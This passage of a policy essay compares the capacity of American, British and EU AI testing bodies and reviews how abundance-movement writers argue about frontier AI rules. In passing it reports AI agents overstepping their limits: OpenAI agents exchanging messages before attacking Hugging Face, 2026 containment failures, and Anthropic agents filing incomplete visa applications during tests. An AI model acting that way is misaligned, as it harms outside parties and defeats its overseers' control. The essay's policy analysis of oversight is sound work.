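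The European Union's AI Office has the opposite problem. It can draw on the Commission's legal powers, including the power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. That year the Commission sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help it test for dangers such as weapons development and loss of control.

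| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | About €9 million for outside testing help, besides its own staff |
| Staff | No permanent director | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Over 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Models tested | Hard to know, since it stopped publishing reports | Over 30 by December 2025 | Little record yet, since enforcement powers date from August 2026 |
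| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Power to stop a model | None of its own | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

None of the three combines proven testers with the power to act on their results. The NSA might come closest if Congress passed the American AI Security Act, which would require it to review models before release. It already has staff with security clearances and expertise in cyberattacks. MeriTalk reports that Representative Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the NSA. But the NSA works in secret, which makes its mistakes harder to detect, and biological weapons are not its main field.

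The sums involved are small by federal standards. Senate appropriators want to give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend hospitals and power grids, about $2.68 billion for 2027. That includes an increase of about $77 million, more than seven times CAISI's budget.

Some Republicans also want to spend more on testing. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A House bill he co-wrote would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026), which would be more than Britain spends.

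A larger budget could also reduce delay. Suppose that holding back one model costs its users $60 billion a year, or more than $1.1 billion a week. If spending $100 million on more testers shortened the review by a single week, it would save users more than eleven times that amount. People who object to slow reviews therefore have as much reason to want a well-staffed reviewer as people who worry about dangerous models do.

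### Licensed private regulators

Government can also buy expertise, or make developers buy it. CAISSI already relies on private help for some of its tools. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemical risks developed in partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose going much further. Gillian Hadfield was then affiliated with OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies their scheme would cover. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their scheme divides the work in four steps:

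1. Government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Government requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. Government polices the private regulators and keeps them competing with one another.

A private regulator might write rules and fine offenders, as an agency would, or build software that continuously samples a company's systems. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools than the public sector would build. A regulator licensed in several countries could also spare developers some duplicate reviews. Hadfield and Clark do not claim the scheme suits every risk.

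Private regulation is least suited to catastrophic risks. A private regulator of hiring software can show that its clients discriminate less, but one that promises to prevent engineered pandemics cannot show that their number has fallen. Government would have to judge the regulator's tests instead, so it would need its own testers.

Competition creates another difficulty, because a developer that chooses its regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year experiment on this problem with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors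 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and these factories cut their pollution.

The result is encouraging for private auditing, but smokestack emissions are easier to measure than an AI model, and there may be too few qualified AI testers to assign them at random. A legislature could still copy the central fund and the repeat checks without creating a single veto point.

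Two California bills from 2025 took up parts of the idea. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would make it compulsory. A lenient certificate would have protected a careless developer from some lawsuits by people it injured. The bill stalled in the state Senate.

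AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to trace, but it does not show that any auditor on it can test a frontier model.

Auditors themselves want stricter rules for their trade. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors and, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), calls the gap a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but the Gujarat study found much the same weakness in a market with no such protection.

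### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could catch problems that a review before release would miss, such as the containment failures of 2026. An evaluator with access to internal records might have noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages before they attacked Hugging Face, whereas METR investigated only afterwards. Embedded evaluators also need not delay anything, because they can work while the developer does.

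The evaluators are in a weak position because they stay at the company's invitation. La Nación notes that the AI companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, and plant owners cannot dismiss them. Federal bank examiners have similar protection.

Even examiners with legal power may fail to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed's review of the collapse concluded that supervisors had seen the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough. Putting evaluators inside an AI laboratory gives them access, but someone must still decide which findings require the company to stop.

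Evaluators who spend years beside a company's engineers may also come to share the engineers' view of acceptable risk. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. Letting them report to a public body without the company's permission would also help, and would make them much more like government inspectors.

### The White House accord and the task force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence combines company controls with private audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, each company should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and prevent them from hacking other systems, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board then review the results.

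President Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". Five weeks later his administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies. On 3 December officials met the signatories and settled some dates. Besides hiring auditors by the end of the year, the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. So far the accord has produced a timetable but no audit that the public could judge.

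Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role government testing would still have if companies hired their own evaluators. One possible role is repeating a sample of the private audits, as the inspectors did in Gujarat. CAISSI would need more staff and compulsory access to do this.

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry. The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force has 120 days to report, until early February 2027. Its charter is to find ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces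 “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Clayton has called the government "the cop on the beat". Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, and he said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. He cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has also rejected a pause and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms.

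By early December Clayton's task force had met companies, demanded that they report incidents, and helped set the accord's dates, but it had not published recommendations or acquired its own testers. Though it relies on existing authority, it can coordinate agencies that already have strong powers. The Commerce Department, for example, used existing authority to suspend Fable 5. Until CAISSI improves, however, those agencies will have little independent evidence to guide them.

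Clayton often compares AI with aviation, where he says government promoted the industry and safety together. Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator relying on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff to do it all itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

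### Koonin's limits on any regulator

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, thinks better staffing would solve only part of the problem. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he doubts, for three reasons, that any government can control the development of more capable models.

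Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant by its buildings, materials and emissions. Koonin argues that training an AI model, by contrast, looks from outside like any other heavy computing, and that anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Countries would also have a strong motive to cheat on an agreement, since AI brings military power as well as wealth. Few voters ever stood to gain from a nuclear weapon, but doctors, farmers and software developers all benefit from AI and would turn against lasting limits on it.

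The first reason is too broad. A small model can be trained on rented computers without attracting notice, but the most capable models require enormous data centres filled with specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments already try to track those chips, with mixed success. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records released that month, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers. The department also restricted trade that month with Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply banned chips to China. Licensing records let officials see part of the trade, but the Megaspeed case supports Koonin's point that buyers find ways around controls.

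His second and third reasons concern international restraint and are less relevant to a two-month review of models sold in the United States. On the review, he argues separately that a bank submits to examiners because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model. But a company that moved would still want American customers, so a rule on sales could apply to it, as the EU's AI Act applies to American developers. Publishing the model is a more serious threat because it cannot be undone.

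Koonin also doubts that tests before release can work when a model has so many possible uses and the technology changes so quickly. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to testing for one specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and Koonin thinks governments might agree on limits in that area.

His own proposal needs a capable regulator too. He would require developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence. He sees merit in letting that body demand fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. To do so, its staff would have to understand the records, and he warns that documentation duties can turn into "compliance theater". He also wants public money for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings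 to find out what it has learned, because this research could make later oversight easier.

He calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". Whether a safety review fits that description depends largely on how long it takes, and a reviewer with enough staff and early access would finish sooner.

### Whether a rule should wait for capacity

The FDA's history shows how creating a duty to review long before funding it can cause delays. Congress tightened the drug law in 1962 but did not let the agency collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers until 1992. During those three decades, patients waited longer for new drugs because the agency was short of staff. After the fees were introduced, the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office.

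An approval requirement for AI should therefore not take effect until the reviewer can do the work. Frazier's sunrise clause would ensure this, despite the risk that legislators would underfund the reviewer. A review that lapses at a deadline is safer to start early, because an understaffed reviewer would delay the developer by only a month or two. The main danger is that people will trust a model more because officials had a chance to examine it.

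Duties to keep records, report incidents and give testers access need not wait. The developer does most of the work, and the agency gains experience with real models, which is what a new agency most lacks. An agency with a legal task also has a stronger case for funding than one that depends on voluntary cooperation. The EU followed roughly this order. Its duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, which gave the AI Office time to recruit.

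Britain built a capable institute without such a law, so a government can also build capacity before it legislates. But the British government could cut the Institute's budget, or a developer could stop cooperating, without breaching any legal duty. The $100 million a year proposed for CAISI has a similar weakness, because it would run only until 2029. If Congress attached a permanent approval requirement to that temporary money, a later Congress could stop every new model by failing to renew the funding.

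## How abundance writers and legislators treat frontier AI

Many of the people who criticized American red tape want the government to do more about frontier AI. Ezra Klein called for public testing of AI models in 2023, two years before *Abundance* came out, and Scott Wiener wrote California's two best-known AI safety bills as well as several of its housing laws. To reconcile the two views, some argue that AI could do irreversible harm, some that the rules would cover only a few large companies, and some that government should be competent enough to test what companies sell. Derek Thompson simply treats AI as an exception. Others in the movement, such as James Pethokoukis, accept that AI may become very powerful but distrust most proposals to restrain it.

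### Klein's case for public testing

Klein wrote in a March 2023 New York Times column, *This Changes Everything*, that people must either adapt to AI much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow it down. He added that even doing both might not be enough. A month later, in *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them*, he reported that many engineers wanted regulation because competition was making their companies cut corners.

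Klein's second column set out five priorities: finding out whether anyone can explain why a model behaves as it does, better security, independent tests and audits, liability for developers, and limits on how human a system may seem. On the first, he compared AI to a nuclear power station, which he would oppose building if its operators could not tell whether the core was about to explode. He was unsure whether AI was like that, but he thought society should decide that question, not a few hundred technologists.

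His argument for testing rests on state capacity. He wanted government to build institutions that could monitor models, and he cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a regulator that does its job well. He thought the FDA was arguably too cautious about new drugs but very good at keeping unsafe ones off the market. He wanted an agency to test AI even though he knew the complaint about slow drug approval. The FAA and the FDA can both keep a product from the public, but he stopped short of proposing a licence for AI.

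Klein and Thompson say little about AI safety in *Abundance*. AI appears in the book's opening picture of life in 2050, in which higher productivity has shortened the working week and the public shares the profits. The month the book was published, Klein said on his podcast that the country was on the verge of a new era and was unprepared for it, partly because nobody knew what preparing would involve. That October he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

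By autumn 2026, Klein was describing a present danger. He said on his podcast that physical infrastructure now depends on software, so people need AI systems to act reliably, and "right now, the AIs are not acting reliably". *The Left Is Right About AI*, an article in The American Conservative by a writer who rarely agrees with Klein, quotes the remark and agrees with it. Such unreliability is a reason to want the tests and audits that Klein listed in 2023, but the remark leaves open who should be able to stop a model that fails them.

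### Harm that nobody can undo

Noah Smith, an economics blogger sympathetic to the abundance movement, has changed his position more than Klein has. *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in February 2026, revisits a 2023 post in which he argued that language models would not destroy humanity. At the time, he thought they could only talk to people. Around the end of 2025, he was still "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

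Software that writes and runs its own code changed his mind. He admits he should have seen it coming, since code is a language too. He now worries most about a terrorist who uses AI to design many viruses at once and to break into the automated laboratories that could make them. He thinks companies everywhere will be tempted to take people out of laboratory work because automation is cheaper. He remains much less worried about an army of robots, because for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world.

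The shift was partly in tone. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, published on 13 February, Smith had written that humanity no longer had much control over its destiny. He later attributed that post's gloom to his pet rabbit being sick. But he said his increased fear of a catastrophe was real, and Shapira, who interviewed him about it, called it "a massive update".

By August he saw "a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth" within a decade or two. He also wrote that nobody knew which precautions would be enough, and that he had not yet joined the debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development. These comments introduce *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, a guest essay by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that also criticises courts for blocking construction under NEPA.

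Fist and Khan consider an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for government help building tools to slow AI development. They find three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. To support the first claim, they cite a simple forecast by METR in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. They concede that a shortage of computing power or data could slow progress.

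They describe three dangers. Some new abilities, such as designing viruses, may help attackers more than defenders. Models may improve faster than companies' methods for controlling them. A company that keeps its best model to itself for months could gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

They conclude that the United States should take "low-regret" steps now, which would have little downside if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. These steps would keep open the option of slowing down without committing anyone to it. *Radical Optionality* makes much the same argument. The approach suits people who dislike permits, because government can prepare to act without making developers wait.

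Smith returned to the subject in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, he argued that sceptics and China needed to become properly scared. He pointed to a 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%. In a later Noahpinion post, he wrote that opponents of a slowdown included "libertarians and techno-optimists" who object to regulating technology on principle.

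Matthew Yglesias has been interested in AI risk for much longer. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls inviting the journalist Kelsey Piper onto his podcast in March 2021 to explain why people should care about AI safety. He had heard the warnings so often that he at first thought little of Coxon's resignation, but he then decided it mattered because most people assume that anyone who truly feared AI would stop building it.

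He proposes an "order of operations" for preventing a reckless rush to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also reports that people concerned with safety once valued openness but now mostly want private testing and evaluation before a release. He asks opponents of regulation to explain why they doubt the danger instead of calling the people who worry about it weird.

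Zvi Mowshowitz founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that campaigns against the Jones Act, the 1920 law that restricts shipping between American ports to American-built vessels. Yet after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Mowshowitz used the argument from irreversibility to defend strict rules for the most capable models. He argued that once such a model escapes or its developer publishes it, nobody can take it back or enforce limits on what criminals or foreign governments do with it. Only the developer can therefore prevent the harm, and has to do it before release.

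Newsom had said he preferred to regulate how people use AI. Mowshowitz thought this would fail to prevent a catastrophe and would burden far more people. He expected an ever-growing list of things that every business using AI must do or avoid, as in the EU. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, shared the concern about burden and gave an example from California, where companies seeking government contracts must document all their uses of generative AI. On this view, safety rules for frontier models are less burdensome than rules on use, at least for everyone who doesn't build those models.

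Mowshowitz went further as AI improved. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, he urges readers not to give up on government action. He also advises them to decide whether they would ideally want a pause before asking how to arrange one, which keeps people from rejecting a pause merely because it looks politically difficult. But the two questions are hard to separate, since a pause in which nobody does safety research may achieve nothing.

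### Thompson's exception

Thompson (2026) makes his main argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May. He begins with an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. In their view, it may create monopolies and displace some workers, but society will adapt to it over decades, as it did to earlier inventions. Thompson calls this one of the wisest things he has read about AI and agrees that the economic evidence supports it so far, because unemployment is low and even radiologists' jobs and wages are still growing.

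Thompson accepts ordinary treatment for AI's effects on jobs, but he does not think its dangers are normal and wants an exception for dangerous models. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say he argues that AI develops abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services".

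In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Thompson leaves the limits of his exception vague. They ask whether he would restrict models that anyone can download, require approval for every new model, or stop the researchers who build them from moving abroad. They fear that without answers the state's powers will keep growing as AI improves. They also doubt that restrictions can keep a dangerous ability out of reach for more than a few months, because competitors and downloadable models catch up quickly.

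They would rather spend those months making society harder to attack. They accept some milder measures, including voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. But they admit that their plan depends on ordinary policymaking, which the federal government does badly, and they think this is one reason restricting a few AI companies looks attractive. The abundance movement has complained about the same weakness for years. Thompson's approach looks better if the government cannot quickly protect water systems and hospitals.

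By September Thompson was puzzled that AI executives signed letters asking the world to slow them down and then returned to work on more powerful models (Thompson 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). He imagines a future species reading these letters and concluding that the writers were delusional. He also asks whether the executives' fears rest on misconceptions about AI and China, so he does not take every industry warning at face value.

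### Rules for a few large companies

Piper now writes for The Argument, a magazine Jerusalem Demsas founded in 2025. Demsas is best known for her work on housing. In a 2024 Vox article, *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked*, Piper observed that a company selling an untested and unusually dangerous car would expect to pay for the deaths it caused. SB 1047 raised the question of how far the same should apply to AI companies.

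She thought there were reasonable arguments for and against the bill, but she rejected Newsom's complaint that it covered only the largest models. In a comment that Zvi quotes, she said there were "very good reasons" for holding the costliest models to separate rules, including that new and small companies could still enter the market easily. An abundance supporter can accept a rule on this ground without believing that AI is uniquely dangerous, because the rule doesn't apply to most of the industry. But to be justified, the rule must also prevent some harm.

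Wiener's laws take a similar approach. As a state senator, he wrote SB 35, the 2017 law that let Tahanan's developers avoid San Francisco's discretionary planning review. It requires cities that have fallen behind on their housing targets to approve projects that meet the cities' written standards and certain other conditions. His SB 79, which Newsom signed less than two weeks after SB 53, overrides local limits on building height and density near major transit stops.

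In both housing and AI, Wiener prefers rules that the legislature writes in advance. His housing laws take decisions away from local officials, and SB 53 does the same for catastrophic risk. His two AI bills did not require approval of individual models, and they put their heaviest duties on companies that could afford to comply.

Wiener has used this parallel in public less than he could have. When Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener said that lawmakers should support innovation while adopting "commonsense guardrails". Supporters of planning review would say the same about housing, so the phrase does not explain his position. The details of his bills better explain why AI needs more rules and housing fewer.

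### Those who lean against new rules

Pethokoukis works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* for readers who favour growth. In *Regulate AI now*, published there in spring 2026, he considered Anton Leicht's argument that public hostility to AI makes regulation inevitable and that delay will only bring worse laws. Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, therefore wants supporters of technology to accept moderate guardrails now and help write them.

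That reason is tactical, and it could persuade someone who thinks AI is fairly safe. Pethokoukis accepted that the pressure was real, and cited a poll in which only 35% of Virginia voters would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. But he also saw a case "for keeping calm".

Pethokoukis is sceptical even though he takes the prospect of powerful AI seriously. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, from July 2026, he says that superintelligence could arrive sooner rather than later and that people should think hard about its effects on the economy and national security. The piece reviews AI 2040, a scenario whose preferred plan is a US-China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. He likens the plan to the 2023 calls for a pause, but he objects mainly to the scenario's economics, in which output doubles every year for several years while employment falls to 12%. A reader could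 agree that this is absurd and still support a two-month safety review. But by August Pethokoukis was attacking "permission slips" in general.

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, has focused on which level of government should regulate AI. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, backed a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters argued that developers could not cope with fifty different sets of rules, which resembles Fukuyama's complaint about accumulation. That argument is compatible with a single federal review, but the proposal included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

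In November 2026, a Breakthrough Journal essay urged the abundance movement to settle five internal arguments. The essay lists "constructing the Machine God" among the movement's tasks, alongside ending the housing crisis and quadrupling the energy supply. The phrase is partly a joke, but it puts AI among the things the movement wants to build. Many members also deal with AI this way in practice, as a question of permits and electricity for data centres. Someone can want faster permits for a data centre and stricter tests for the models inside it. The Institute for Progress argues for both faster permits and preparations to slow AI.

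Donations may intensify the disagreement. The essay cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could create up to $100 billion for philanthropy, much of it held by people who favour abundance and progress groups. The American Prospect, a critic of the movement, puts the movement's current funding at tens of millions of dollars a year. Frontier AI rules would apply to the companies that produced this wealth, but many of their employees have asked for slower AI development, so it is hard to predict which side the donations would help.

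### Who supports a particular rule

Anyone who wanted to endorse a specific AI rule in 2026 had several options. Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have a way to throttle their models and would let senior federal officials order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would have outside experts check that leading developers follow their safety protocols. The experts would report a catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then stop the use of a model. Neither bill had reached a committee vote by August. In July, Illinois passed a law that requires outside audits of developers' safety plans starting in 2028.

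| Person | Worried about AI, or supporting rules, since | Main reason | Most specific measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | March 2023 | Capable government | Public testing and audits, and liability for developers |
| Thompson | May 2026 or earlier | Plain exception | Restrictions on what companies may sell |
| Yglesias | March 2021 | Irreversible harm | Steps to prevent a rush to self-improving AI |
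| Smith | February 2026, after doubting the danger in 2023 | Irreversible harm | No particular rule in his February or August posts |
| Piper | March 2021 or earlier | Few regulated firms | Separate treatment for the most expensive models |
| Wiener | 2024 | Few regulated firms, judging by his bills | SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Mowshowitz | 2024 or earlier | Irreversible harm | Safety duties on developers before release, as in SB 1047 |

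Smith is the only one of the seven who clearly reversed an earlier view. Thompson's and Smith's positions on particular bills are the hardest to determine, because someone who fears AI could support anything from SB 53 to a shutdown order. Wiener and Mowshowitz both supported SB 1047, which makes their positions the easiest to determine.

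## Are abundance supporters of AI safety rules inconsistent?

Wiener and Klein both want more oversight of frontier AI and fewer people able to block construction. Critics on the right and the left have attacked the abundance movement's stance on AI, though they disagree about what that stance is.

### Two opposite charges

Pethokoukis (2026) made the charge from the pro-growth side on 21 September 2026, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*. He blames an aversion, shared by people across the political spectrum, to the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism, and says their "calls for a permanent ban on 'superintelligence' were inevitable". Two days later, Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quoted Senator Bernie Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the issue.

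A permanent ban is much stricter than what most abundance writers have proposed. Someone could think a ban is foolish and still support the public testing Klein proposed or Wiener's bills.

The left makes almost the reverse complaint. In the New Republic article *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog group, argues that the movement is too close to the AI industry. Speakers at the movement's 2025 conference included Dean Ball, who wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia's director of infrastructure policy. Two technology trade associations were among the sponsors. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising body, includes AI in its five core policy areas but not public transport.

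AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* calls the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI to justify expanding its energy needs". The institute expects AI companies to use the agenda to obtain subsidies and electricity, including from fossil fuels. In a separate account of how regulation lost support, it argues that the fight over SB 1047 "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation", and mainly blames the AI companies, leading Democrats and the Trump administration. Its evidence against abundance is about power stations and data centres, with little about safety rules for models.

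Pethokoukis describes a movement that has come to fear AI, while Gyauch-Lewis describes one that promotes it. Each is right about some of its members. Inclusive Abundance's list of abundance organisations even includes the American Enterprise Institute, where Pethokoukis works. Remarks by Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, support both descriptions. According to Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), he told a panel that Klein wrote his part of *Abundance* to reconcile progressives with Silicon Valley. But The New Republic reports that he also recalled answering a question about the movement's position on AI with "We want nothing to do with that".

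The left is also divided over AI. Noahpinion's *Roundup #88* describes a "civil war" between progressives who think AI is dangerous, including Sanders, and those who think it is fake, including his former communications director David Sirota. People who consider AI a bubble can still object to a data centre's fumes or its effect on electricity bills, but these objections have no bearing on whether officials should test a model for dangerous abilities.

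Disagreement among its members doesn't make a coalition inconsistent, since only a person or organisation can hold two incompatible views. Gyauch-Lewis accepts that nothing in abundance thought requires anyone to promote AI. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026), by a producer of the conference, concedes that the movement is "often aligned with the interests of capital", though it points out that rival movements also depend on billionaires. Funding may explain why a group talks more about data centres than about testing, but it cannot show that the case for testing contradicts the case against vetoes.

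### What would make the position inconsistent

Opposing one rule and supporting another is not a contradiction. It becomes one if a writer opposes environmental review on a general principle, supports an AI rule that breaks the same principle, and has no reason for the exception that also applies outside AI. A reader can check this in four steps:

1. Write down the principle the writer uses against rules on housing or energy.
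2. Ask whether the AI rule breaks it. SB 53 lets nobody stop a release, so it doesn't break a principle against vetoes.
3. If the rule does break the principle, state the reason for the exception without mentioning AI.
4. Apply that reason to the rules the writer rejects. If it would justify one of them, the writer must accept that rule, narrow the reason or give up the exception.

Some people oppose permission requirements on principle. PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation* and thinks AI will benefit humanity "if we allow it". Support for licensing AI models would be hard to reconcile with his principle, but he doesn't support it. Klein and Thompson never adopted that principle, and their favourite example of success is a large government programme.

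The table applies the fourth step to five reasons for treating frontier AI differently.

| Reason, stated generally | Would it justify nuclear licensing? | Environmental review of a railway? | Local review of housing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm would be irreversible | Yes | Yes, since a species can die out | Yes, since nobody can restore a demolished building |
| The harm would be irreversible and could kill millions | Doubtful, judging by past accidents | No | No |
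| The harm falls on people who never agreed to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The maker cannot foresee what the product will be able to do | Mostly no | No | No |
| The rule covers only a few large companies | Yes | Yes, for the biggest projects | No |

Two of the five reasons do not also justify most of the rules these writers dislike. Thompson's exception relies on the fourth, because he argues that AI develops abilities its makers do not expect. That reason would also justify strict controls on experiments that alter viruses, which he could readily accept. But it also covers harmless surprises, so he needs to add that the unexpected abilities could be very dangerous.

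### Opponents of housing also feared permanent harm

Neighbours who oppose a new block of flats often say it will change their street forever, and they may be right, because cities rarely pull down new flats. If irreversibility alone were enough reason to stop a project, most of the reviews that abundance writers criticise would be justified.

Smith and Mowshowitz need the narrower claim that some AI failures could kill so many people that society could not correct its mistake. A block of flats poses no such risk. Housing also has a long record, so a city can compare a neighbour's prediction with what happened after thousands of similar buildings went up. Nobody can check a prediction about superintelligence this way, so the fear is harder to refute but also harder to support.

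Nuclear power is a harder comparison because its early opponents also feared a large-scale disaster that experience could not yet rule out. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* draws the parallel in its title. In PJ Media, the author Alex Epstein compares the "anti-AI movement" with opposition to fossil fuels and says both deny large benefits, exaggerate hazards and overlook ways of managing them. The deaths that followed the German and Japanese reactor closures show how much harm such errors can do.

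Supporters of AI rules therefore have to explain why their fear is better founded. They can cite the containment failures of 2026 and the simulated cyberattacks, which show that AI systems have dangerous abilities but don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Past false alarms are a reason to be cautious about a new warning, but they don't prove it wrong. Even Pethokoukis, who likens AI safety campaigners to climate activists, grants that carbon pollution is "a real problem".

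Yglesias complains that some sceptics merely point out that science-fiction writers had the same worry, instead of arguing about the danger itself. Three weeks later, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* that AI "doomers" had borrowed their script from a Frank Herbert novel. But where a fear came from doesn't show whether it is justified. The Abundance Institute's paper *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* is more careful. It accepts that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats" and that many critics have argued without trying to terrify anyone, so its complaint about panic does not apply to those critics.

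### What consistency requires of an AI licence

Someone who supports requiring approval for frontier models should also accept that a reactor needs a licence. Most abundance writers can accept this with little difficulty, because they object mainly to how American nuclear licensing works. Breakthrough Journal lists "encouraging progress" on nuclear regulation among the movement's achievements.

For example, an executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the standard that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics say this standard sets no limit on how much protection the regulator can require. When a reactor becomes cheaper to run, its owner can afford more protection, and the regulator can then demand it even if the remaining risk is tiny.

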